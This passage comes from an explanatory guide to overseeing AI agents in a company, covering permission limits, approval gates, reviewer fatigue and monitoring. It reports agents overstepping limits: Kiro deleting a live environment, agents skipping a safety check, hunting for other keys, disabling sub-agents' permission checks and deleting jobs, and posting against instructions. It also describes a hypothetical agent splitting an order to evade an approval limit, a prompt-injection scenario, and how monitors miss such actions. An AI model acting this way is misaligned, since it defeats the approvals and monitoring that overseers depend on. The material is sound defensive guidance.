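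Agents that write code or change data should do so on a test system, with no credential for the live one. Replit separated the two after its agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database. The officer decides who may move a change from test to live, and engineers build a test copy realistic enough to expose faults. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes sealed-off environments as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The distributor's engineers also cannot build a test copy for agents inside bought software. The pharmaceutical company MSD confines such agents to their supplier's own product by default, according to IMDA.

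Total spending needs a cap, even when large orders require approval. The reordering agent must wait for approval at $5,000, but it could place 100 orders of $4,900 in one night and spend $490,000 without any approval. It could also split a $12,000 order into three to stay below the threshold. The officer should set a spending limit per night and per supplier, a little above the busiest night on record, and engineers program the ordering system to refuse anything beyond it. Hourly caps can limit actions that cost nothing, such as sending emails. The customer-service agent answers about 30 enquiries an hour if they arrive evenly. With a cap of 100 emails an hour, a fault that staff notice after three hours will have reached at most 300 customers.

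A two-person rule requires two employees to approve an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the archive of old orders. The officer decides which actions the rule covers and who may approve them. An agent and the employee running it count as one person. Engineers set up the system to hold each such action until two people have approved it from their own accounts.

Someone also has to check that the limits work. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends attempting disallowed actions before deployment. At the distributor, an engineer could use the reordering agent's credentials to try to add a supplier, place a $6,000 order without approval and open the payroll. All three should fail, and the engineer should repeat the tests whenever the agent's permissions change.

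### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lost access to a cost-tracking service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report on the cause, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes to the system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon treated the agent as an extension of its operator, with the same permissions. Such changes would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer, and quoted a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

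Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

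Amazon also said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* notes that, according to the Financial Times, Amazon had acknowledged a second incident. Both may be true, since Amazon had earlier said that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

The two accounts differ on blame, but a safety officer would respond to both in much the same way. In the Financial Times version, an agent with an engineer's full access chose a drastic remedy and needed no one else's approval. The officer would give the agent its own narrower role, without permission to delete a live environment, and again require a second person's approval. In Amazon's version, the engineer's access was too broad to begin with. The officer would then have to review employees' permissions as well, since an agent using an employee's login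 also gets any permissions the employee shouldn't have. IMDA's rule of thumb is that an agent should have no more access than the person it works for. Kiro seems to have met that standard, but it offers little protection when the person has too much access.

Amazon is right that the excess permission was dangerous with any tool. But the degree of danger depends on how likely the tool is to use the permission, and an experienced engineer would probably not have deleted a live environment to fix a fault. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, and outsiders have no data to check this. The officer need not settle the question, because removing a permission that nobody needs does little harm either way. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but this is weaker protection than removing the permission, since users configure which actions the agent can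 take. Amazon was also pushing the use of such tools. Its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Roytburg cites in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). One lasted about six hours and left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, as Rogelberg notes in *Proceed with caution* (2026).

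The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting about the outages. According to his briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that a paper prepared for the meeting had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference beforehand, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Roytburg also cites a note obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

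Amazon disputed most of this. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI, and called the meeting a routine weekly review. It conceded that its systems had let the engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon did not identify the incident involving AI tools, so it is unclear whether that was the six-hour failure.

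If Amazon is right, tighter permissions for the agent would not have helped, because the agent only gave advice and a person with broad access acted on it. The officer would instead remove outdated documents from the material agents search, and have engineers release every change to a small part of the site first. At the distributor, a similar failure could begin with last year's price list in a shared folder. If the Financial Times is right, AI-assisted changes needed closer review, and Amazon's managers chose to provide it by requiring approval. A company can announce a sign-off rule in a day, but it then has to find senior engineers with enough time to read the changes properly.

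### The cost of approval

Suppose the distributor's gates stop 2% of its agents' 600,000 weekly actions, and that each request takes a person one minute:

600,000 × 0.02 × 1 minute = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours

That is full-time work for five people. At a rate of 2%, with ten actions per task and no more than one gate in any task, one task in five would wait for a person. The real share could be higher. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, requires an engineer's approval for 30% of its internal IT tickets.

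One minute per request is a rough estimate. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to decide on an ordinary request and 33 seconds on one that explained its consequences. At those speeds, the 12,000 requests would take 54 or 111 hours. Reviewing code takes far longer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers working with an agent spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect. If every request took that long, the distributor would need 54 full-time reviewers.

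Budgets rarely include the time people spend approving agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that most of them considered supervision demanding even when their workload had fallen. It recommends that managers count supervision as work. At the distributor, the owner should include approval time in the case for each new agent, or clerks will have to fit it in between their other jobs.

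### How well people review agents

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Both lead people to approve requests they would otherwise have refused.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

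Anthropic has a reason to publicise the comparison because it sells the alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing at stake, which probably made them less careful than engineers working on their own company's database. Even so, real users behave similarly, approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the permission requests are harmless, so the high approval rate is partly justified, but people do seem more willing to reject a whole plan than a single command.

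Many users stop reviewing altogether. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session.

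People are better at catching bad requests in experiments where such requests are more frequent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants who decided on every action separately blocked 60% of these excessive actions. Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked. An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be busier, so the officer should settle as many cases as possible in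 advance with "allow" or "never".

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people decide on agents' requests. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent may use email and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless and would pass ordinary permission checks. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

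| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43% | 10% |
| The same, plus the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 13% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The one-sentence summary beat the log by eight percentage points, but that difference is within the margin of error. Reviewers who were more careful also refused more legitimate requests. If the distributor's staff refused 14% of legitimate requests, they would hold up about 1,700 a week.

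Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, but extra vigilance after a failure may fade quickly.

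The rarity of bad requests cannot explain all the differences between the studies, which also had different participants and tasks, but it should still worry the distributor. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. If one gated action in 10,000 is wrong, as in the earlier example, the distributor's staff would see about one bad request a week among 12,000. If they refused 13.6% of those bad requests, they would stop one every six weeks, after about 1,200 hours of reviewing. Gated actions probably go wrong more often than others, but even at ten times the rate, staff would review for about 120 hours to stop one bad request.

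Adding a second approver can still let most bad requests through. If two people each miss 86% of bad requests independently, about 75% get past both. A two-person rule is therefore best kept for a few actions that both people have time to examine.

### Choosing which actions need approval

The distributor can make better use of the same 200 hours by requiring approval for fewer actions. If 0.2% of actions needed approval, staff would have 1,200 requests a week and ten minutes for each.

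IMDA recommends human approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users may also set their own, for instance on purchases above a certain amount. Reversibility is the best place to start, because when staff can easily undo an action, they can review a sample afterwards instead of approving each one. An agent's risk tier already reflects whether staff could undo its worst action. To place checkpoints, the officer considers whether staff could undo the actions each of the agent's tools allows.

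| Action at the distributor | Can staff undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a note to an invoice | Yes, in minutes | No gate; a clerk checks a sample |
| Ordering less than $5,000 of stock | Usually, perhaps for a fee | Caps per night and per supplier |
| Ordering $5,000 or more | Only at real expense | A buyer approves |
| Emailing a customer | No | Rate cap; a person approves unusual messages |
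| Changing a supplier's bank details | Not once money has gone out | No agent has permission; two employees do it |

Engineers can often make an action reversible, which removes the need for human approval. They can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, or release payments the next morning. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends checkpoints and rollback, so that developers can undo mistakes rather than catch every one beforehand.

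The companies in IMDA's case studies set different limits on what agents may do without human approval. Dayos scores IT tickets by severity, reversibility and whether human review is feasible. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent may not work on the last 10%, which includes security changes. The Singapore bank OCBC has agents draft reports on where private-banking clients' wealth came from, but people make the decisions. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection.

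Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. Approval for a type of command can be permanent, but a later command needs fresh approval if it looks suspicious. These are the companies' own descriptions, and none of the four gives a figure for how often its reviewers catch a bad request.

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. A buyer who sees "Order 4,000 boxes of gloves for $38,000; this is 11 weeks' supply and the limit is six" has a reason to refuse that "Approve purchase order 48213?" would not show. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language for the same reason. For a complicated task, the approver may do better to edit the agent's plan than to accept or reject it. For a high-risk action, the company can require a written reason.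 If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

Automated checks can take over some routine approval requests. Claude Code's check blocks actions it classifies as risky and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Testing the reviewers

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that people approve without reading, but an excellent reviewer would also approve nearly everything if only one request in 10,000 were bad. Response times are a little more informative, because someone who takes two seconds over a $38,000 order has probably not read it. Neither measure shows how many bad requests a reviewer would catch.

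The officer can measure that directly by planting requests that staff should refuse. Anthropic's experiment is a good model. Engineers send a false request through the normal queue, disconnected from any tool, so approving it only creates a record. The requests should copy plausible failures, such as an order for a year's supply or an email with another customer's address in it. Staff should know the company does this, but not when, and should see the result immediately after each decision. The officer should also include some unusual but legitimate requests, to find reviewers who refuse anything odd.

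With 20 false requests a week, the distributor would have 100 results in five weeks. If reviewers refused 14, their true refusal rate for false requests would probably be between 9% and 22%, and the officer should not count the gate as protection. The officer could then cut the number of approval requests, rewrite them or take the permission away from the agent. If reviewers refused 90, the rate would probably be between 83% and 94%, which is good enough for a $5,000 order but not for deleting the order archive. The false requests would also raise the share of bad requests from one in 10,000 to about one in 600, which may itself keep reviewers more alert.

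## Monitoring agents at work

If the distributor requires approval for 0.2% of its agents' actions, the other 598,800 each week go ahead before anyone reviews them. The safety officer relies on monitoring to learn whether any of these actions broke a rule. A monitor is software, often another language model, that reads traces and raises alerts for people to check.

### A task that succeeds by a forbidden route

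Suppose the reordering agent finds one night that the warehouse is short of gloves.

| Time | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Checks glove stock | 1.5 weeks' supply |
| 02:11 | Orders $12,000 of gloves from supplier A | On hold until a buyer approves |
| 02:12 | Orders $4,000 of gloves from supplier A | Order goes through |
| 02:12 | Orders $4,000 of gloves from supplier B | Order goes through |
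| 02:13 | Orders $4,000 of gloves from supplier C | Order goes through |
| 02:14 | Reports that glove stock will be back on target | Task complete |

The agent split a $12,000 order into three smaller orders, each below the $5,000 approval limit. The task is a breach because the full order should have waited for a buyer's approval.

Ordinary software alerts would miss what happened in the glove task, because it finished on time and without an error. Such alerts usually depend on exceptions, error rates and missed service targets, according to Iyer's *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026). For agents, Iyer proposes alerts on unexpected chains of actions, attempts to gain wider access during a task, and irreversible actions outside the declared scope. Most of these alerts require some understanding of what the agent did.

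Iyer used modelled scenarios rather than observations of real teams, but Anthropic gives examples of all three signals, adapted from its log of incidents with coding agents. When a software release failed a safety check, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent got a login error and searched configuration files for other keys. A third, asked to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else.

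Sometimes each step an agent takes looks acceptable, and the problem is visible only in the whole run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model published them there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already used the submitted method.

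### What the trace must contain

The three successful orders look normal by themselves, so a reviewer can recognise the glove breach only if the trace includes the order that went on hold. Iyer argues that an audit has to reconstruct an agent's whole path, because the agent chooses its tools and data as it goes.

For each task, engineers should record who or what started it, the versions of the model and instructions, and every tool request with its details and result. They should record every approval with the approver's name, and any documents the agent read, since a hidden instruction in a supplier's email might explain why the agent placed a strange order. They should store these records where the agent has no permission to change them.

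A company that keeps no record of its agents' actions may learn of a breach only from the damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), published on the security blog rud.is, describes such a case at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

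Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off both Anthropic's filter for dangerous biological content on its contractors' chats and the log of what the filter would have flagged. Both were off for eleven months. Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the raw transcripts.

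The distributor can test its logging every day. A short program compares the number of orders the ordering system received from agents with the number in the traces. Engineers also run one harmless task that breaks a rule and check that an alert arrives.

### Fixed rules, and a model for the rest

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a trace meets a set condition, such as an agent using a tool that is not listed in the agent's register entry. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests alerts on repeated failed steps and unusual sequences of tool requests. Claude Code has more than twenty default rules for actions to block, including deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logging and changing the agent's own permissions. A language model applies those rules, but simple conditions need only ordinary software, which costs little to run and gives the same answer every time.

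Fixed rules catch only what somebody has anticipated. The distributor might have a rule against placing several orders with one supplier in a night, but none against placing several orders for one product. So a model also reads the traces. The monitoring software sends the model the task, the list of actions, and the agent's purpose and prohibited uses from the register, and asks whether the agent did anything unauthorised. For the gloves, the model might return a high risk score and one sentence: "Three orders totalling $12,000 followed a hold on the same purchase, with no approval on record."

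What the monitoring model reads affects its accuracy. Anthropic's check for Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. The company removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could mislead the check, and tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. Accuracy fell when Anthropic put both back. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the check missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

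In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly took the user to have agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history. The distributor can reduce such mistakes by giving its monitor the list of recorded approvals, so that it does not have to infer them from conversation.

An agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as help it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real computer systems during security tests, apparently believing that the systems were simulated, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their reasoning. It also found that new monitors that read the reasoning would have caught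 two of the three incidents in the July report but missed the most worrying one, because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Claude Code's check, which ignores reasoning, would have blocked two of the three.

Some monitors work while the task is running. After the GitHub episode and other failures, OpenAI built one that follows the whole run and can pause it for the user to review. In a replay of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the agent was allowed to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. A safety officer should probably record that as a near miss.

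### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that half of the fleet's 60 weekly failures are breaches, which makes 30 breaches in 60,000 tasks. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks. Every week it produces:

True alerts: 30 × 0.90 = 27

False alerts: 59,970 × 0.01 ≈ 600

Share of alerts that are real: 27 / 627 ≈ 4%

Most of the alerts are false because there are about 2,000 harmless tasks for each breach, not because the monitor is especially bad. Even a small error rate on the harmless tasks can produce more false alerts than real ones. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless task in 2,200.

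Reading every alert, at ten minutes each, would take staff about 105 hours a week, and they would find a real breach about once every four hours. They would soon develop the same fatigue as people who approve too many requests.

A second-stage check can remove most of the false alerts. Claude Code has a fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to err on the side of blocking, and a slower check that examines only what the filter has flagged. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower check added, the system wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The slower check therefore removed about 95% of the false alerts but let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught. If a second check did equally well at the distributor, it would leave 24 true alerts and 28 false ones.

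The officer can also set the monitor's alert thresholds by tier, keeping it sensitive for high-tier agents and requiring stronger evidence before it raises an alert about the rest. Suppose the high-tier agents carry out 6,000 tasks a week and commit 20 of the 30 breaches. At the original settings, the monitor gives 18 true alerts and 60 false ones for them. For the other 54,000 tasks, a stricter threshold might catch 60% of the breaches and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless tasks, giving 6 true alerts and 54 false ones.

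| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share real | Breaches missed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 27 | 600 | 4% | 3 | 105 |
| With a second-stage check | 24 | 28 | 46% | 6 | 9 |
| With tiered thresholds | 24 | 114 | 17% | 6 | 23 |

Each change doubles the number of missed breaches to six. With tiered thresholds, only two of those six would involve high-tier agents, compared with about four under the second-stage check. That difference may well justify the extra 14 hours of reading.

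These results depend heavily on the catch rate, which is hard to know in advance. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which permitted and forbidden targets were close together. The check missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) in that test. The distributor can therefore learn little from a supplier's published catch rate about how well a check would work on its own orders and emails.

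### Ranking and closing alerts

People should first see the alerts that could matter most. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method from safety-critical industries that ranks faults by their consequences. Its rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automated monitoring, which cut the number people had to read by a factor of 43. This approach depends on the severity rules being right, so someone should occasionally read a few of the findings left to automated monitoring.

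The monitoring system should also merge alerts that have a single cause. If a faulty tool leads the customer-service agent to send 200 bad emails, an analyst needs one alert with a count of 200. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, still lists merging related alerts as an open problem, along with alert fatigue and choosing thresholds.

At the distributor, an analyst working for the safety officer opens the glove alert at half past eight. It shows the one-sentence reason, the order on hold and the three that went through, with a link to the full trace. The analyst finds no approval on record and checks with the purchasing manager, who says nobody agreed to the purchase by phone either. The manager keeps one order and cancels the others for a small fee. The analyst closes the alert as a breach, and the officer asks engineers to add a nightly limit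 per product, so that a fixed rule will catch the next case.

The purchasing manager owns the agent and can supply facts, but should not be able to close alerts about it. To close an alert as a false alarm, the analyst should have to cite the instruction or approval that authorised the agent's action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A second analyst at the distributor could reread 20 dismissed alerts each week.

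*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording which version of the monitor produced each verdict, since a new version may have different weaknesses. It also recommends deciding how much an alert pauses, from a single action to the whole fleet. The most serious alerts go straight to whoever is on call.

### What companies have found

By March 2026, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations, or at most one run in 10,000, raised alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff testing the system. The company's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed the alerts. No real conversation raised an alert of the highest severity. The low alert rate is encouraging, but it covers only coding agents used inside a company that builds such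 agents.

According to its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic checks different kinds of internal traffic at different rates. One monitor ran over all output with extended reasoning from its most common agent software. A more thorough monitor, which also read the agents' inputs, covered 25% of the traffic from that software in which agents took actions, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. One monitor flagged 1.2% of what it checked, close to the distributor's 1%. After a second stage filtered out common false alarms, researchers read about 50 traces a week.

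Anthropic's later search for security incidents was much larger, although it mostly covered tests and training rather than ordinary work. A first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which a model then reviewed. The search found the four incidents already known and nothing else as serious. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access.

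Customers' results are harder to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production*, published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of coding sessions at the software company Gusto included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the check is effective. But at Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The blocks at Gusto could therefore be mostly false alarms or mostly correct, and only someone who read the blocked actions could tell which.

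### Estimating what the monitor misses

Breaches that raise no alert have to be found in other ways. One is to compare the alerts with problems that employees have reported separately. OpenAI did this and found that its monitor had flagged all of them, but employees tend to report what is easy to notice, and the same cases may be easy for a monitor to detect. Planting breaches to test the monitor is also useful, but it covers only the kinds that somebody has thought of. To estimate the total number of misses, people have to read a random sample of the tasks that the monitor did not flag.

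The samples need to be large. Each week the distributor has 627 alerts and 59,373 unflagged tasks. Suppose an analyst reads 300 of the unflagged tasks, chosen at random, and finds no breach. By the rule of three, the share of unflagged tasks with a breach is below 1%, which still allows for about 594 missed breaches a week. Reading the sample takes 15 hours at three minutes per task.

After 20 weeks and 6,000 clean traces, the limit falls to 0.05%, or about 30 missed breaches a week. The monitor catches 27 a week, so its true catch rate could still be as low as 27 in 57, or 47%. To confirm a 90% catch rate this way, the analyst would have to read about 59,000 clean traces, nearly the fleet's entire output for a week. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that researchers often have no agreed way to measure how often agents fail; the amount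 of reading required may be one reason.

The analyst can get more from the same hours by reading more of the tasks where a missed breach would be most harmful or most likely. Suppose the analyst reads 300 unflagged tasks by high-tier agents, out of about 6,000, and 300 by other agents, out of about 54,000. The only breach found is in a high-tier task. Each high-tier task in the sample represents about 20 tasks, so the estimate is 20 missed breaches a week. An analyst who treated all 600 as one random sample would wrongly estimate 100.

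Even the weighted estimate is rough. One breach in a sample of 300 is consistent with about one to 110 breaches a week among high-tier agents, and finding none in the sample from the other agents is consistent with up to 540 more. The samples are still worth reading because they can reveal a monitor that is failing badly, and each breach found can be the basis for a new fixed rule.

### Cost, privacy and traces the company cannot see

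Storing traces is cheap. If each action adds 20 kilobytes of text, the distributor's fleet produces about 12 gigabytes a week, and a year's traces fit on one ordinary disk. Having a model read them costs more. If each task takes 50,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) and the price is assumed to be $1 per million tokens, the monitor would cost $3,000 a week. If it read only instructions and tool requests, and these made up a tenth of the text, the cost would fall to $300 a week.

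Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what the company keeps. Traces contain customers' emails and whatever employees typed, and they show who was working and when. But deleting traces too soon hides problems that develop slowly. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it has caught some attacks only by looking across many requests. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data may object.

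The distributor could reasonably compromise by keeping full traces for 90 days, and tool requests and approvals for longer, subject to any legal minimum. Software can mask names and account numbers before the monitor reads a trace. Analysts open a full trace only for an alert or a sample, and the system records each time they do. Totals may be enough for broader questions. For example, Anthropic studied about 400,000 coding sessions with a method designed to preserve privacy.

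The company should also promise not to use traces to judge employees' performance. Otherwise staff may move their work to personal accounts, where the company has no traces. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted in a survey to uploading business information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). In the same survey, 25% of companies that had deployed AI quickly reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

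Agents in purchased software are the hardest to monitor, because the supplier may keep the traces. Even a company that builds its own agents may receive an incomplete record from the model provider. According to rud.is, Anthropic gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning by default, and for Claude Fable 5 it also shortens some of the text between tool requests, to stop competitors from copying its models.

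Some large companies avoid the problem by keeping agents on their own systems. *AI agents are going rogue* (Kell, 2026) reports that Intuit, which makes financial software, tracks every AI request and records every response. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, refuses to authorise agents from outside suppliers, partly to keep full visibility. It has built a platform that about 90,000 employees can use.

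The distributor is too small for that. Before buying an agent, it can ask the supplier for an export of every tool request and result. If the supplier refuses, the distributor can still log what the agent does in the company's databases and ordering system. That record would show the three glove orders, but perhaps not the earlier hold or the email that prompted the purchase. An agent with such an incomplete trace should not be allowed to do anything staff cannot undo.

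## Measuring the safety of the whole fleet

The safety officer learns from alerts and samples what went wrong in particular tasks. The company's directors will also want to know whether the whole fleet is becoming safer. Trucking companies face the same question about hundreds of drivers, and US regulators publish in detail how they answer it.

### The truck fleet safety manager

A safety manager at a trucking company is responsible for drivers who work alone, often hundreds of miles away. In the US, the rules come mostly from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses.

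The company must keep a qualification file on every driver until three years after the driver leaves. *General requirements for driver qualification files*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires the file to include the job application, driving records from the licensing authorities, a road test certificate or its equivalent, and proof of medical fitness. *Annual inquiry and review of driving record* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) requires the company to request each driver's record again at least once every 12 months.

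The manager also enforces limits on working hours. FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* says that after 10 hours off, a driver carrying goods may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. Drivers must take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving, and must stop driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight. The National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations* explains that these limits reduce time on task and leave time for sleep.

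An electronic recorder in the cab logs the driver's hours. At the roadside, inspectors check drivers and vehicles, and can order either out of service until the fault is corrected. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) classes tampering with a recorder as an acute violation, so a single case found by an investigator can put the whole company on the agency's list for attention.

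Many companies fit their vehicles with cameras and sensors that record risky driving. In 2017, Jennifer Bell and colleagues at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health published a test of whether these recorders change behaviour, using vehicles from local trucking and from oil and gas support work. Drivers in the test group had only a warning light after a harsh manoeuvre in one period, and in another they had both the light and coaching from supervisors, who went through videos of risky driving with them. A control group had neither. With lights and coaching, the odds of risky driving fell to about half those in the control group, while lights alone made no clear difference. The study measured risky driving, so it does not show how many crashes coaching prevents. The results suggest that recording risky driving does little unless someone acts on the recordings, and the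 same is probably true of monitoring agents.

The manager's main result is the crash rate. J. J. Keller's *motor carrier fitness rating factors*, a compliance company's copy of the federal rule, gives the formula:

crash rate = recordable crashes in 12 months × 1,000,000 / miles driven in those 12 months

If a company's 100 trucks each drive 100,000 miles a year and have 12 crashes in total, its rate is 1.2 crashes per million miles. For newly registered companies, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the limit at 1.5, or 1.7 for those working in urban areas. A single crash would give a company with five such trucks a rate of 2.0, which is above both limits. The rule copied by J. J. Keller therefore applies the rate only once a company has had two crashes in 12 months.

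Some crashes are not the trucker's fault, such as when a car hits a truck waiting at a red light. A company can send FMCSA evidence that an eligible crash was not preventable. If the agency agrees, the crash stays on the public record with a label but no longer counts towards the company's score.

### How the federal score works

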